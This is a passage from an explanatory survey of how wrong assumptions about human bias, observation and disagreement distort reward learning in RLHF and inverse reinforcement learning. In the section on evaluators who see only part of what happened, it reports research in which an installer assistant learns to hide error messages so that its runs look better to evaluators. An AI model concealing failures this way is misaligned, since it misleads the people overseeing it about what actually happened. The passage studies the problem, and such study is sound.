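Assuming that people are noisier does not help either. A lower beta makes each answer count for less, so the learner updates more slowly but in the same direction. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* describes a test on comparisons in which the biased response wins three times in four, about as often as B does. Its remedy lowers beta only for answers that a separate language model judges to be biased, so it relies on information that the comparisons do not contain.

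### Good predictions and wrong values

In tasks with many steps, a learner can predict nearly everything a person does and still be wrong about why. Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers she enjoys boring tasks will predict her actions correctly 99% of the time. A learner that identifies her goal could predict every day correctly, but if it gets the details of her plan wrong and mispredicts two days, it scores 98%. A designer who chose between the two by accuracy would then pick the learner that is wrong about what she values.

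The mistake becomes visible when the situation changes. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the learner that ignores her goal predicts that she will keep doing the boring task. An assistant that relied on this learner might hide the shortcut or find her more boring work.

One objection is that real behaviour is more detailed than this, so a learner with information about a student's upcoming exam should be able to predict which pages she will turn to. Steinhardt and Evans consider this reasonable, but they point to the history of language modelling. Linguists describe sentences as trees of nested phrases, yet models that treated text largely as a sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built around those trees. The trees made a difference only in cases too rare to affect the average score much. Long-term goals might likewise affect behaviour mainly on a few unusual days.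 Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward and concentrating on getting those right. This would help with the boring task, but the designer would have to know in advance that day 100 is the informative one.

The available data make long-term plans harder to see. Many internet services hold short records of many people, which show what people do at one moment but not what it leads to. Services that follow the same user for years still record mostly online behaviour. They may record every evening a student spent reading course notes, but not the exam she passed or the internship she got because of it. To a learning algorithm with only these records, she appears to read the notes for their own sake.

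Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a woman who procrastinates. She has nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and doing it lowers her utility by 1. She receives a reward some time after doing it, minus a tiny penalty for each day she waits. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, but she does it on the ninth.

*Hyperbolic discounting* can explain such behaviour. A hyperbolic discounter's value for a future reward falls steeply over the first days of delay and more slowly after that. Suppose a delay of one day halves the weight she gives to work or a reward, and a delay of two days cuts it to a third. Doing the work counts as −1, and the paper is worth 2.5 on the day after she writes it. Writing today is then worth −1 + 1.25, or 0.25, while writing tomorrow is worth −0.5 + 0.83, or 0.33. So although she cares about the paper more than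 twice as much as she dislikes the work, she puts off writing every day, intending to do it tomorrow, until the last day, when the only alternative is not writing it at all.

One of the simulated learners assumed that she chose well apart from random noise, and had to infer both the reward and the amount of noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she finished on the last day, it attributed her whole pattern of behaviour to a high level of noise, and after nine days of observations its estimate of the reward was roughly back where it had started. The other learner allowed that she might discount hyperbolically, and never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task.

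The noise parameter partly protected the first learner by letting it discard evidence that made no sense under its model of the human, but this happened only on day nine. An assistant that acted on day six might have cancelled the task for her.

Even a learner that could predict what a person would do in every conceivable situation might get that person's values wrong. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, but most people would still not want his assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. Armstrong and Mindermann made this problem precise, and more accurate prediction does not solve it. Steinhardt and Evans mention that the choices people make after long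 thought, expert advice or a trial period might be better evidence, but add that turning this idea into a workable and safe algorithm remains difficult.

### Biases as changes to a planning rule

Chan and colleagues measured how much damage different biases do. They simulated people, because nobody can check an inference about a real person's reward against the truth, and nobody can assign a real person a single bias. Their starting point was the *Bellman update*, a standard rule for finding the best course of action in a task with many steps:

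value of a situation = the highest, over the available actions, of the expected (immediate reward + γ × value of the next situation)

The discount factor γ (gamma) determines how much future rewards count. A program applies the rule repeatedly to every situation until the values stop changing. A rational person then takes the action with the highest value. Chan and colleagues produced eight kinds of irrational planner by altering one part of the rule at a time.

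| Planner | Change to the Bellman update |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Replaces the highest value with an average weighted towards better actions |
| Illusion of control | Exaggerates or understates how likely the most probable outcome is |
| Optimism or pessimism | Gives good outcomes too much or too little probability |
| Prospect | Compresses large gains and losses, and weights losses differently from gains |
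| Extremal | Counts the best moment along the way instead of the total |
| Myopic discount | Uses a smaller γ, so later rewards count for less |
| Myopic planning | Ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

Each planner has a number that sets the strength of its bias. For the illusion of control, this number is a power n. The person raises the probability of each outcome to the power n and rescales the results to add up to 1. If an action has an 80% chance of success and n is 2, the person acts as if the chance were 94%.

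Chan and colleagues then generated 20 random problems. Each had ten situations with two actions apiece, and each action led at random to one of two next situations. Three of the ten situations carried a reward, and each reward could take four values, which gave 64 possible combinations. The learner watched a simulated person for 3, 15 or 30 steps and updated its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule. Because the updating was exact, any poor results must come from the behaviour or the human model, not from a weak algorithm.

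Their measure was *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the learner ends up giving to the true reward. Lower is better, and a learner that gives the true reward a probability of 1 scores 0. If all 64 rewards start out equally likely, a learner that ignores the behaviour scores 4.16.

### Worse than not learning

When the person had one of the other biases and the learner assumed Boltzmann rationality, the learner sometimes inferred so poorly that it would have done better to keep its prior. The example of the two flights shows how this can happen. A learner that ignores the traveller's answers gives the truth a probability of 50%, for a log loss of 0.69. After 20 answers, a learner that interprets them using the wrong human model gives the truth a probability of about one in 10,000, for a log loss of 9.2.

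The wrong human model did far more harm than the biases themselves. With a correct model, the learner's results varied moderately from one bias to another, and assuming Boltzmann rationality caused a loss much larger than this variation. Chan and colleagues found the same in a simulated driving task. They illustrate the mechanism on a small grid, where a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because a better one, farther away, lies beyond her planning horizon. The Boltzmann learner assumes she considered both and concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one.

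The setting of beta probably explains part of the damage. Chan and colleagues fixed it at 10 for the Boltzmann learner in the random problems. With a beta that high, mistakes have almost no probability under the model even when two options differ in value by only 1, so a few biased choices can nearly rule out the true reward. The learner given the procrastinator's choices could raise its estimate of the noise, and the probability it assigned to the true preferences ended near the prior instead of far below it. A Boltzmann learner that fitted beta to each person might have failed less badly, although it could still have treated a consistent bias only as noise or preference.

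Learners that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than the Boltzmann learner in many cases. Assuming the wrong type could also help if it was similar enough to the real one. In one test, the simulated people ignored everything beyond a fixed horizon, while the learner assumed that they discounted the future too heavily. Another test swapped the two biases. Both learners beat the one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

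In the flight example, the traveller's answers imply that A is worse by 1, and the learner corrects for the banner by adding its assumed bias towards B back to A. If it assumes a bias of 1.5 instead of 2, it infers that A is better by 0.5, which understates her preference but leads to the right booking. Any assumed bias above 1 gives the right sign. But if she had ignored the banner and really preferred B by 1, a learner that corrected for a bias of 2 would have reversed her preference just as badly as the Boltzmann learner does in the original case. Correcting for a bias helps only if the designer has good reason to think that people have it. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves bounds on how far an error in the human model can carry over into the inferred reward.

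### Why a known bias can reveal more than rational behaviour

Chan and colleagues found, contrary to their expectation, that a learner with the correct human model can infer the reward better from a biased person than from a rational one. Given enough data, this happened for at least one strength of every type of bias except the prospect type. With 30 steps of behaviour, the best results came from a strongly optimistic person. The second best came from a person with the reverse of the illusion of control, who treats likely and unlikely outcomes as almost equally probable.

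A rational person may do the same thing under several different rewards. On a small icy grid with holes in it, one reward is worth 4 and the other is worth either 0 or 1. A rational person walks around a hole to reach the larger reward in both cases, so watching her reveals nothing about the smaller one. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1. That route is worse for her, but the learner can tell from her choice whether the smaller reward is worth 0 or 1.

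The driving task shows the same effect quantitatively. A simulated driver wants to keep up its speed while merging into a lane with two slower cars. Four possible rewards differ in how much the driver cares about speed. The driver plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the learner knows which.

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.69 | 50% |
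| 5 steps | 0.82 | 44% |
| 7 steps | 1.38 | 25% |

The learner found out almost nothing from the driver who planned furthest ahead, scoring about the same as a blind guess among the four rewards (1.39). That driver merged between the two cars whatever the reward. Drivers with shorter horizons did the same if they cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake the front car if they cared a lot. This difference let the learner rule out about half of the rewards, so it learned most from a driver who drove badly.

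Chan and colleagues repeated the test with a method that produces a single estimate of the reward. The similarity between the directions of the estimated and true rewards was 0.999 out of 1 for a horizon of 3, but only 0.35 for a horizon of 7. However, they started the search from the true reward to keep it from getting stuck, which a learner could not do in practice. A car following the inferred reward drove best with the estimate from a horizon of 5, so a closer estimate did not always mean better driving.

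They also proved that the difference can be as large as possible. Suppose one option is worth a positive whole number and the other is worth 0. A rational person always takes the valuable option, so her choices don't reveal how much it is worth. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it more often the more it is worth, so a learner that knew her exact policy could work out its value.

In practice, the learner would have to know her beta and estimate her error rate from a limited number of choices. With a beta of 1, she errs about once in 150 choices if the option is worth 5 and about once in 400 if it is worth 6, so the learner would need hundreds of observations to tell the two values apart.

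This extra information matters only if the learner needs more than the order of a person's preferences. An assistant that always faces the same choice could imitate a rational person. But suppose the prize is now available only through a gamble that wins it 40% of the time and loses 1 otherwise. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is worth at least 2, but not if it is worth 1. Knowing that someone always accepted the prize when it was free doesn't help the assistant tell which is true. Chan and colleagues prove that there are sets of new environments in which acting well requires exactly the information that can be learned from Boltzmann-rational behaviour but not from rational behaviour.

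*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) supports this part of the result for people who are still learning a task. It assumes only that a person's average shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks to zero over time. From this, an observer can infer only her preferred action in each situation. If she is also Boltzmann-rational, the observer can estimate the size of her rewards, with an error that depends on how often she visits each situation. The paper cautions, however, that nobody could follow the Boltzmann model perfectly without knowing the value of every action precisely, which is a strange assumption to make about a person with limited abilities.

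A roughly correct human model was often enough to beat the Boltzmann assumption, but Chan and colleagues say that learning more from biased people than from rational ones requires a precise model. They also compared each bias at its most favourable strength, which no one can choose for a real person. At many other strengths, especially at the extremes, biased behaviour was less informative than rational behaviour.

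The simulations also leave out much of what makes human error hard to model. Each simulated person had one bias with a constant strength, while real people have several at once, some of which psychologists may not have described yet. "The right type of bias" had a clear meaning because Chan and colleagues had picked the type from a list of eight. Most of their results come from small artificial problems, and they call for replications in more realistic settings. They suggest that people might be trained to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly so that robots can learn more from them. Testing this would require studies with real people, who may not be short-sighted in the way the robot's human model assumes.

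## Wrong assumptions about what the person saw, believed or was choosing between

A learner can also infer the wrong values from someone who chooses sensibly if it is wrong about her situation. It may assume that she rejected an option she never noticed, or that she saw everything she was asked to judge. It may also treat answers from people with different needs as if they came from one person.

### Options the person never considered

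A shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, fuller pack in a dull wrapper. A learner that assumes she compared the two concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) uses this example to introduce errors about the *choice set*, the options a person picks from. The Boltzmann formula weighs each option against the others in this set, so a wrong set makes the likelihood wrong even if the rest of the human model is right.

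Suppose the traveller cares about money, and a search page shows her two flights. Flight X is cheaper and slower than flight Y. Flight Z, on a second page she never opens, is cheaper and slower still. To someone who cares about money, Z is worth 2, X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0. To someone who cares about time, the values are reversed. The assistant starts at 50% for each priority and assumes a beta of 1. The traveller picks X.

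| Flights the assistant assumes she saw | Chance of X if she cares about money | Chance of X if she cares about time | Belief in money after she picks X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y (correct) | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| X, Y and Z | 24% | 24% | 50% |
| X and Z | 27% | 73% | 27% |

In the last row, the assistant assumes she picked the faster and more expensive of two flights, so it infers the opposite of her real priority. Ten such choices would put its odds at about 22,000 to 1 in favour of time. In the middle row, the assistant learns nothing when she picks X, but her occasional mistakes mislead it. With a beta of 1 she picks Y 27% of the time, and each pick of Y multiplies the odds in favour of time by about 7.4. More choices from the same page therefore don't help in either case, unless the assistant assumes that she saw only X and Z, when a single pick of Y proves its list wrong. Freedman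 and colleagues say a robot that observes such an "impossible" choice should fall back on a safe default behaviour.

They classify the remaining errors by whether the person could have picked the best option on either list, and by how the learner's list differs from hers. To measure the effect of these errors, they simulated a person demonstrating routes across four grids with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. She always demonstrated the best route on her list, and the learner inferred how much she minded lava and extra steps. *Regret* here is the true reward lost compared with a learner that had the right list, so it is negative when the wrong list happened to work better.

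| Class | Could she pick the best option? | Learner's list compared with hers | Average regret | Learner's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves some options out | 0.04 | Usually too high |
| A2 | Yes | Adds some options | −0.04 | Usually too low |
| A3 | Yes | Leaves some out and adds others | −0.001 | Usually too high |
| B2 | No | Adds some options | 0.23 | Usually too low |
| B3 | No | Leaves some out and adds others | 2.06 | No clear tendency |

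The median regret was zero in every class, because the learner often chose the same route even with the wrong list. When the person could pick the best option, the errors did little harm on average. Freedman and colleagues also prove that the expected regret is exactly zero under two conditions: the person would make the same choice from either list, and swapping her list with the learner's gives an equally likely case. Each loss then has a matching gain in the swapped case. The result doesn't cover a designer who habitually leaves out the same kind of option, because that violates the second condition.

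B3 is the severe class because the person's choice may be the worst option on the learner's list. In one example, she can demonstrate only two poor routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. The learner's list also includes several shorter routes that cross less lava, so the learner infers that she wants to walk a long way through lava. One of the 24 runs in this class, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for half of the class's average regret.

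Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers who are unsure should assume a long list, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. The best argument for this is that a long list usually includes some options worse than the one the person chose, so her choice is less likely to look like the worst available. The average gain in A2 is weaker support, because it is tiny compared with the variation between runs. But adding even one option can do harm. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the learner's list also included a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The learner drew badly wrong conclusions from her detour through the lava, and the regret was 0.67.

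*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites these experiments as evidence that assuming the wrong choice set can be catastrophic. To avoid this error, an assistant could find out what the person was choosing between, for example by recording which flights the page displayed or asking the traveller whether she had seen the cheaper one. Pairwise comparisons largely avoid the problem because both options are on the screen, although the person may not have examined them properly.

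### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment with human feedback in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. These evaluators wanted the hand to grasp the ball and mistakenly believed that it had.

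*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an evaluator who sees only an observation of each run of a task, such as a log file. Her belief about what happened assigns a probability to each run that could have produced the log. Her comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the value she expects given each log in place of the run's actual value. The paper calls this model of the evaluator optimistic because real evaluators also make other mistakes. The learner wrongly assumes that she saw everything, so it treats a run's apparent value as its actual value. Training then produces the policy whose runs look best to her.

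One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −5 because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Doing nothing is worth 0, and half of all attempts fail. When the log is blank, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant didn't try, so she values a blank log at −0.5.

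| Policy | True average value | Average value as it appears to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 1 | 1 |
| Hide errors | 0.5 | 2.75 |

The learner prefers to hide errors, and more comparisons would strengthen that preference. Showing errors would look better only if the person thought a blank log meant a hidden failure more than 80% of the time.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. On average, the evaluator overestimates the learned policy's runs by more than the best policy's, and the learned policy looks better to the evaluator overall. The definition doesn't require the assistant to intend anything.

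The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which a policy makes the evaluator underestimate it less but achieves less. Suppose another installer normally records only errors, so a success leaves a blank log. A detailed log would prove the success, but having to read it lowers the success's value to the user from 6 to 5. If the evaluator thinks a blank log has only a 10% chance of meaning success and otherwise means that the assistant did nothing, a silent success looks worth 0.6. Training therefore favors the detailed log. Telling evaluators to be more suspicious of blank logs may replace hidden errors with needless detail.

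At least one of the two problems must occur if the log depends only on what happened and the learned policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse. The proof follows from how the averages are related:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

If the apparent value is higher and the true value is lower, either overestimation has increased or underestimation has decreased. Lang and colleagues point out that direct preference optimization has the same problem.

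### What the evaluator's beliefs can reveal

If the learner knows what the evaluator believes on seeing each log, it can attribute her answer to what she thought had happened. Even then, unlimited comparisons may not determine the values of all the runs. Lang and colleagues prove that the answers leave two things undetermined. One is a constant added to every value, which doesn't change which policy is best. The other, which they call the *ambiguity*, is the set of changes to the values that average to zero under every belief the evaluator might form.

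In the first software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two cases equally likely when she sees it. If both are worth 6, her answers will be the same as if an ordinary success were worth −4 and a success with errors suppressed 16, since both pairs average 6. A learner that settled on the second pair would still have the assistant suppress errors, even with an exact model of her beliefs. To tell the two pairs apart, it needs a log that shows which command the assistant ran, or some evaluations by people with full access.

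In the second example the ambiguity disappears, so knowing the evaluator's beliefs is enough. Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated evaluator, in two settings each. A learner that accounted for her beliefs found the best policy in three of the four settings, while the ordinary learner never did. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred values, though the multiplier depends on the task and can be large.

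The method requires a probability for every possible run given every log, which nobody could write down for a real computer system. People don't form such detailed beliefs anyway. In their follow-up, Lang and Forré instead assume an evaluator thinks in terms of a limited number of features. For code, these might be validity, simplicity, syntax errors and security vulnerabilities. The value of a piece of code is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much she likes or dislikes it. Her rating is the same weighted sum, but over the features she believes are present.

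Suppose she rates a valid program at 5 because she has missed a vulnerability in it. If she never notices a vulnerability in any program, her ratings don't show how much she dislikes vulnerabilities, or even whether she does. But if she notices one in another program that is otherwise the same and rates it at 1, the learner can infer that a vulnerability lowers the value by 4 and correct the first program's value to 1. This rating helps because it reflects the effect of a vulnerability, which the earlier ratings did not. A thousand more ratings of programs whose vulnerabilities she missed would not help. The learner must also know which vulnerabilities she noticed and which she missed.

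Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine all the values if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator has believed she saw. The learner can use a broader set of features than the evaluator's own concepts, provided that this set can represent every combination of values and ratings that her concepts allow. But a broader set can leave more ambiguity, so the learner may need ratings of more varied examples.

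In practice, they suggest taking the features from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, which might contain human concepts in a form that a simple linear formula could extract. They call the proposal preliminary, and the paper is theoretical. The approach also needs an accurate account of what the system did, which is hard to get for tasks that evaluators find hard to check.

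### Pooled answers and the Borda count

Learners usually pool answers from many people without recording who gave which answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the answers but is not an input to the learned reward, such as the rater's identity, the instructions she followed or a passing error of judgement. They imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions and is trained on its users' comparisons. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The chatbot therefore learns to leave it out, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but very harmful to the students who need the grant.

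Suppose 60% of people gain 1 from option A over option B, while the other 40% lose 10. If everyone picks what is better for them, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and a learner using the Bradley-Terry formula infers that A is better by about 0.4. But B is better by 3.4 on average, because 40% of 10 is 4 and 60% of 1 is 0.6. If the minority lost only 1, A would be better by 0.2 on average, yet the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the order of average values, even from unlimited comparisons of this kind.

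Random error makes the answers depend somewhat on how much people care. If everyone in the example is Boltzmann-rational with a beta of 1, the majority picks A only 73% of the time and the minority almost never does. A then wins 44% of the comparisons, and the learner correctly ranks B first. But people who stand to lose a thousand already pick B almost every time, so there is a limit to how much their stakes can affect the result. In an example from *The Sign Estimator* (2025), 70% of a Boltzmann-rational population gain 1 from an option, and the standard method ranks that option first however much the other 30% lose.

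With more than two options, the learned order follows the *Borda count*, which here is an option's average share of wins against all the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often. The fit is best when each option's predicted number of wins matches its actual number, apart from a small adjustment that keeps the scores finite. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the option with the most actual wins must get the highest score.

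The Borda count comes from voting theory, where its faults are well known. Suppose the 60% rank A above B and B above a new option C, while the 40% rank B first, then C, then A.

| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The learner now ranks B above A, although A still wins 60% of direct comparisons between the two and nobody has changed their mind about either. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as an inherited fault of the method, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head. In this example the change favours the option with the higher average value, but only because of how people rank C.

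The learned order matches the order of average values if, along with a technical requirement, people's departures from the average are independent across options and have the same distribution for each. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because people's need for grant information varies far more than their need for most other advice.

Average value may not be the right goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and the Borda count gives those preferences less weight. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) leaves open whether to aim for an average, a separate reward for each group or person, or a compromise acceptable to everyone. An average also requires a common scale for different people's values, which comparisons don't provide.

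Pooling also gives raters a reason to misreport. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves, under its model of raters, that anyone with some influence on the result gains by exaggerating how strongly they feel, and would always gain more by exaggerating further.

### Finding out why people disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The learner didn't know which question each rater had answered. Visible features of the text explained 53% of the variation in scores for the combined data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone. The lower figure for the combined data showed that something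 hidden was affecting the answers.

The ranges also helped resist *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a harmful response from a chatbot. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25% of these prompts. A model that judged each response by the bottom of its range preferred it for 13%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The improvement came from using the bottom of the range, because the same model preferred the harmful response for 32% of the prompts when it used the average score. The method needs no record of which instructions a rater followed, but it can't determine whether disagreement comes from different values, different instructions or carelessness.

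Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices between two options can't settle this either. Three very different populations can all split evenly between A and B:

| Population | Two different people disagree | One person disagrees with herself when asked again | Declines to choose if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | Never |
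| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | Never |
| Nobody has a preference, but everyone must choose | 50% | 50% | Always |

A designer would want to average out the wavering in the first population and offer the two groups in the second different responses. For the third, asking another question might be better. Collecting more anonymous answers would only confirm the even split. Saravanan and colleagues show that asking the same people twice measures how much of the disagreement is stable, and that letting people decline measures how often they have no clear preference. A designer needs both measurements to tell all three populations apart.

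These measurements also assume that a rater's repeated answers are independent apart from her stable tendencies, so a rater who remembers her first answer and repeats it will seem to have a firmer preference than she does. A stable difference may also reflect a shared bias rather than a difference in values. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that persistent disagreement need not reflect values worth preserving. They tested their methods only on simulated data constructed to match their theory.

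Asking people twice would reveal the two groups in the 60–40 example, but not that one of them stands to lose ten times as much as the other gains. Raheja and Pochhi recommend using rankings of three or more responses to identify types of rater, but these rankings don't directly measure the size of a loss either. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a reward to numerical ratings of value would recover the average, but raters would have to report their values accurately and on the same scale.

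*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to answer as well as their choices. It assumes the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person accumulates evidence for each option until it reaches a threshold, and tends to reach it sooner if her preference is strong. Under this model, anonymous choices and response times are enough to estimate the population's average preference, and the estimate gets more accurate with more data. But a rater who answers quickly out of habit would look like someone with a strong preference.

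## Which errors in the human model leave the inferred values usable

Some errors in a human model reverse the values a learner infers, while others make no difference to what the learner does. Every human model is wrong somewhere, so designers need a general way to tell the two kinds of error apart. Two research groups have proved theorems about this but drawn nearly opposite lessons. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the human model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues conclude that inferred rewards get more accurate as human models do. The theorems are compatible because the two groups measure errors differently and make different assumptions about which rewards people might have.

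### The same best policy or the same ranking

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) consider a learner with unlimited data. The person's planner turns her true reward into a policy, and the learner infers a reward that would produce exactly that policy under its human model. They call the human model *robust* to an error if the inferred reward is good enough whatever the true reward is.

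An inferred reward can be "good enough" by either of two standards. The weaker one requires the inferred and true rewards to have the same optimal policies. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The ranking matters when an assistant can't follow the best policy, for example because a flight has sold out or the budget is too small.

Two reward functions can look very different and still rank every policy identically. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number preserves the ranking, as do two less obvious changes.

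*Potential shaping* moves reward from one step to another. Suppose the traveller gets a bonus for arriving at a hub airport and pays it back when she leaves. Routes through the hub are then worth the same as before. If her discount factor γ is 0.9, a payment of 10 on the next step counts as 9 now, so a bonus of 9 cancels it exactly. In general, a designer can attach any number Φ to each situation and change the rewards as follows:

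new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(situation she enters) − Φ(situation she leaves)

*S′-redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action (S′ stands for the next situation). A standby ticket gives the traveller a 50% chance of an earlier flight. The ticket is worth 2 on average if the earlier flight is worth 4 to her and missing it is worth 0, and also if the earlier flight is worth 1 and missing it is worth 3. Her decision to buy it depends only on that average.

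Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of rescaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. A learner with a correct Boltzmann model can't tell apart rewards that differ only by shaping or redistribution, but this is harmless as long as the discount factor and the environment stay the same.

### What the standard models tolerate

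A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality finds the right optimal policies if, in every situation, the person takes each action with nonzero probability and takes the best actions most often. The exponential formula can otherwise be quite wrong. If a banner adds 0.5 to the apparent value of flight B when flight A is better by 1, the traveller still picks A 62% of the time. The learner infers that A is better by 0.5, which understates the difference but still leads to the right booking.

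This condition ensures only that the learner gets the top choice right. Suppose the traveller prefers A to B and B to C, but a distracting label makes her pick A 40% of the time, C 35% and B 25%. The learner correctly books A, but if A sells out, it books C even though she prefers B.

"Best" here means best if every later action is also the best one, but people can have good reasons to choose differently; someone who knows she slips on ice may sensibly avoid a short path beside a hole. The maximum-entropy model also breaks the condition because it adds value for having options. In the earlier example, it valued a stopover with two onward flights worth 10 each at 10.7. If a direct flight is worth 10.3, a maximum-entropy traveller picks the stopover 60% of the time. A learner that uses the ordinary Boltzmann formula, with the value of the best later action, wrongly concludes that the stopover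 is better, so these two standard human models are not safe substitutes for each other.

| Human model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if each action has some probability and the best actions have the most | A wrong temperature only |
| Maximum-entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on entropy only |

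Assuming that the person chooses perfectly does worst. This is because the learner then treats every action the person takes as one of the best, and because even flawless choices fit many rewards with different rankings.

The inferred values preserve a person's full ranking only if the person is Boltzmann-rational with the same temperature in every situation. That temperature can differ from the one the learner assumes, and it can differ between people. Suppose a window seat is worth 1 more to a traveller than an aisle seat, and a nearby hotel is worth 3 more than a distant one. She chooses seats carefully, with a beta (inverse temperature) of 2, and hotels in a hurry, with a beta of 0.2. The learner assumes a beta of 1 for both.

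| Decision | True gap | Her beta | Picks the better option | Gap inferred with a beta of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat | 1 | 2 | 88% | 2 |
| Hotel | 3 | 0.2 | 65% | 0.6 |

The learner can estimate only the product of beta and the gap. It would still book the window seat and the nearby hotel, because both estimated gaps have the right sign. But if the budget covers only one of them, it buys the seat, gaining 1 instead of 3. If her beta had been 0.5 for both decisions, the learner would have inferred gaps of 0.5 and 1.5, half the true values, and correctly chosen the hotel.

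### Errors about the future and about what actions do

The theorems above assume that the learner knows the person's discount factor and the *dynamics* (how likely each action is to lead to each outcome). Skalse and Abate show that no standard model can guarantee the right optimal policies if either is wrong. Their proof covers any human model in which potential shaping or S′-redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged, so adding psychological detail to a model will usually not avoid the problem. This is a practical problem because researchers often pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely.

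An ordinary mistake about discounting can distort the inferred values. Suppose a membership card costs the traveller 7.5 today and is worth 0.1 to her every day from tomorrow, indefinitely. With her discount factor of 0.98, the benefits add up to 4.9, which is 2.6 less than the price, so she buys the card about 7% of the time. The learner knows the price but assumes a discount factor of 0.99, at which a benefit of 0.1 a day would add up to 9.9. Because she rarely buys the card, the learner infers that the daily benefit is worth only 0.05 to her, half the true figure. It would then turn down a one-day pass costing 0.07, which she would be right to buy.

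The dynamics cause a similar problem. Skalse and Abate describe a robot on a slippery grid, where an attempt to move right takes it straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, so both average 1. With matching numbers for the other directions, the two rewards produce identical behaviour on the slippery grid. On a grid where the robot always moves as intended, one favours going right and the other going left. A learner that watches behaviour on the slippery grid can't tell the rewards apart, so it may use the wrong reward if it plans for the other grid.

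This example also shows why inferred rewards may not transfer to new environments. Even if one of the standard human models is correct, the rewards inferred with it aren't guaranteed to produce the right optimal policies once the dynamics or the discount factor change. The rewards are still safe to use if only the starting situation changes.

Prior knowledge about the reward can remove some of these failures. If the designer knows that only one step carries reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm, because it no longer affects which policy is best. Skalse and Abate found few restrictions that help this cleanly. In 2023 they presumed that a nearly correct discount factor and nearly correct dynamics would give a nearly correct ranking, but left the question to later work.

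### A bound on the damage

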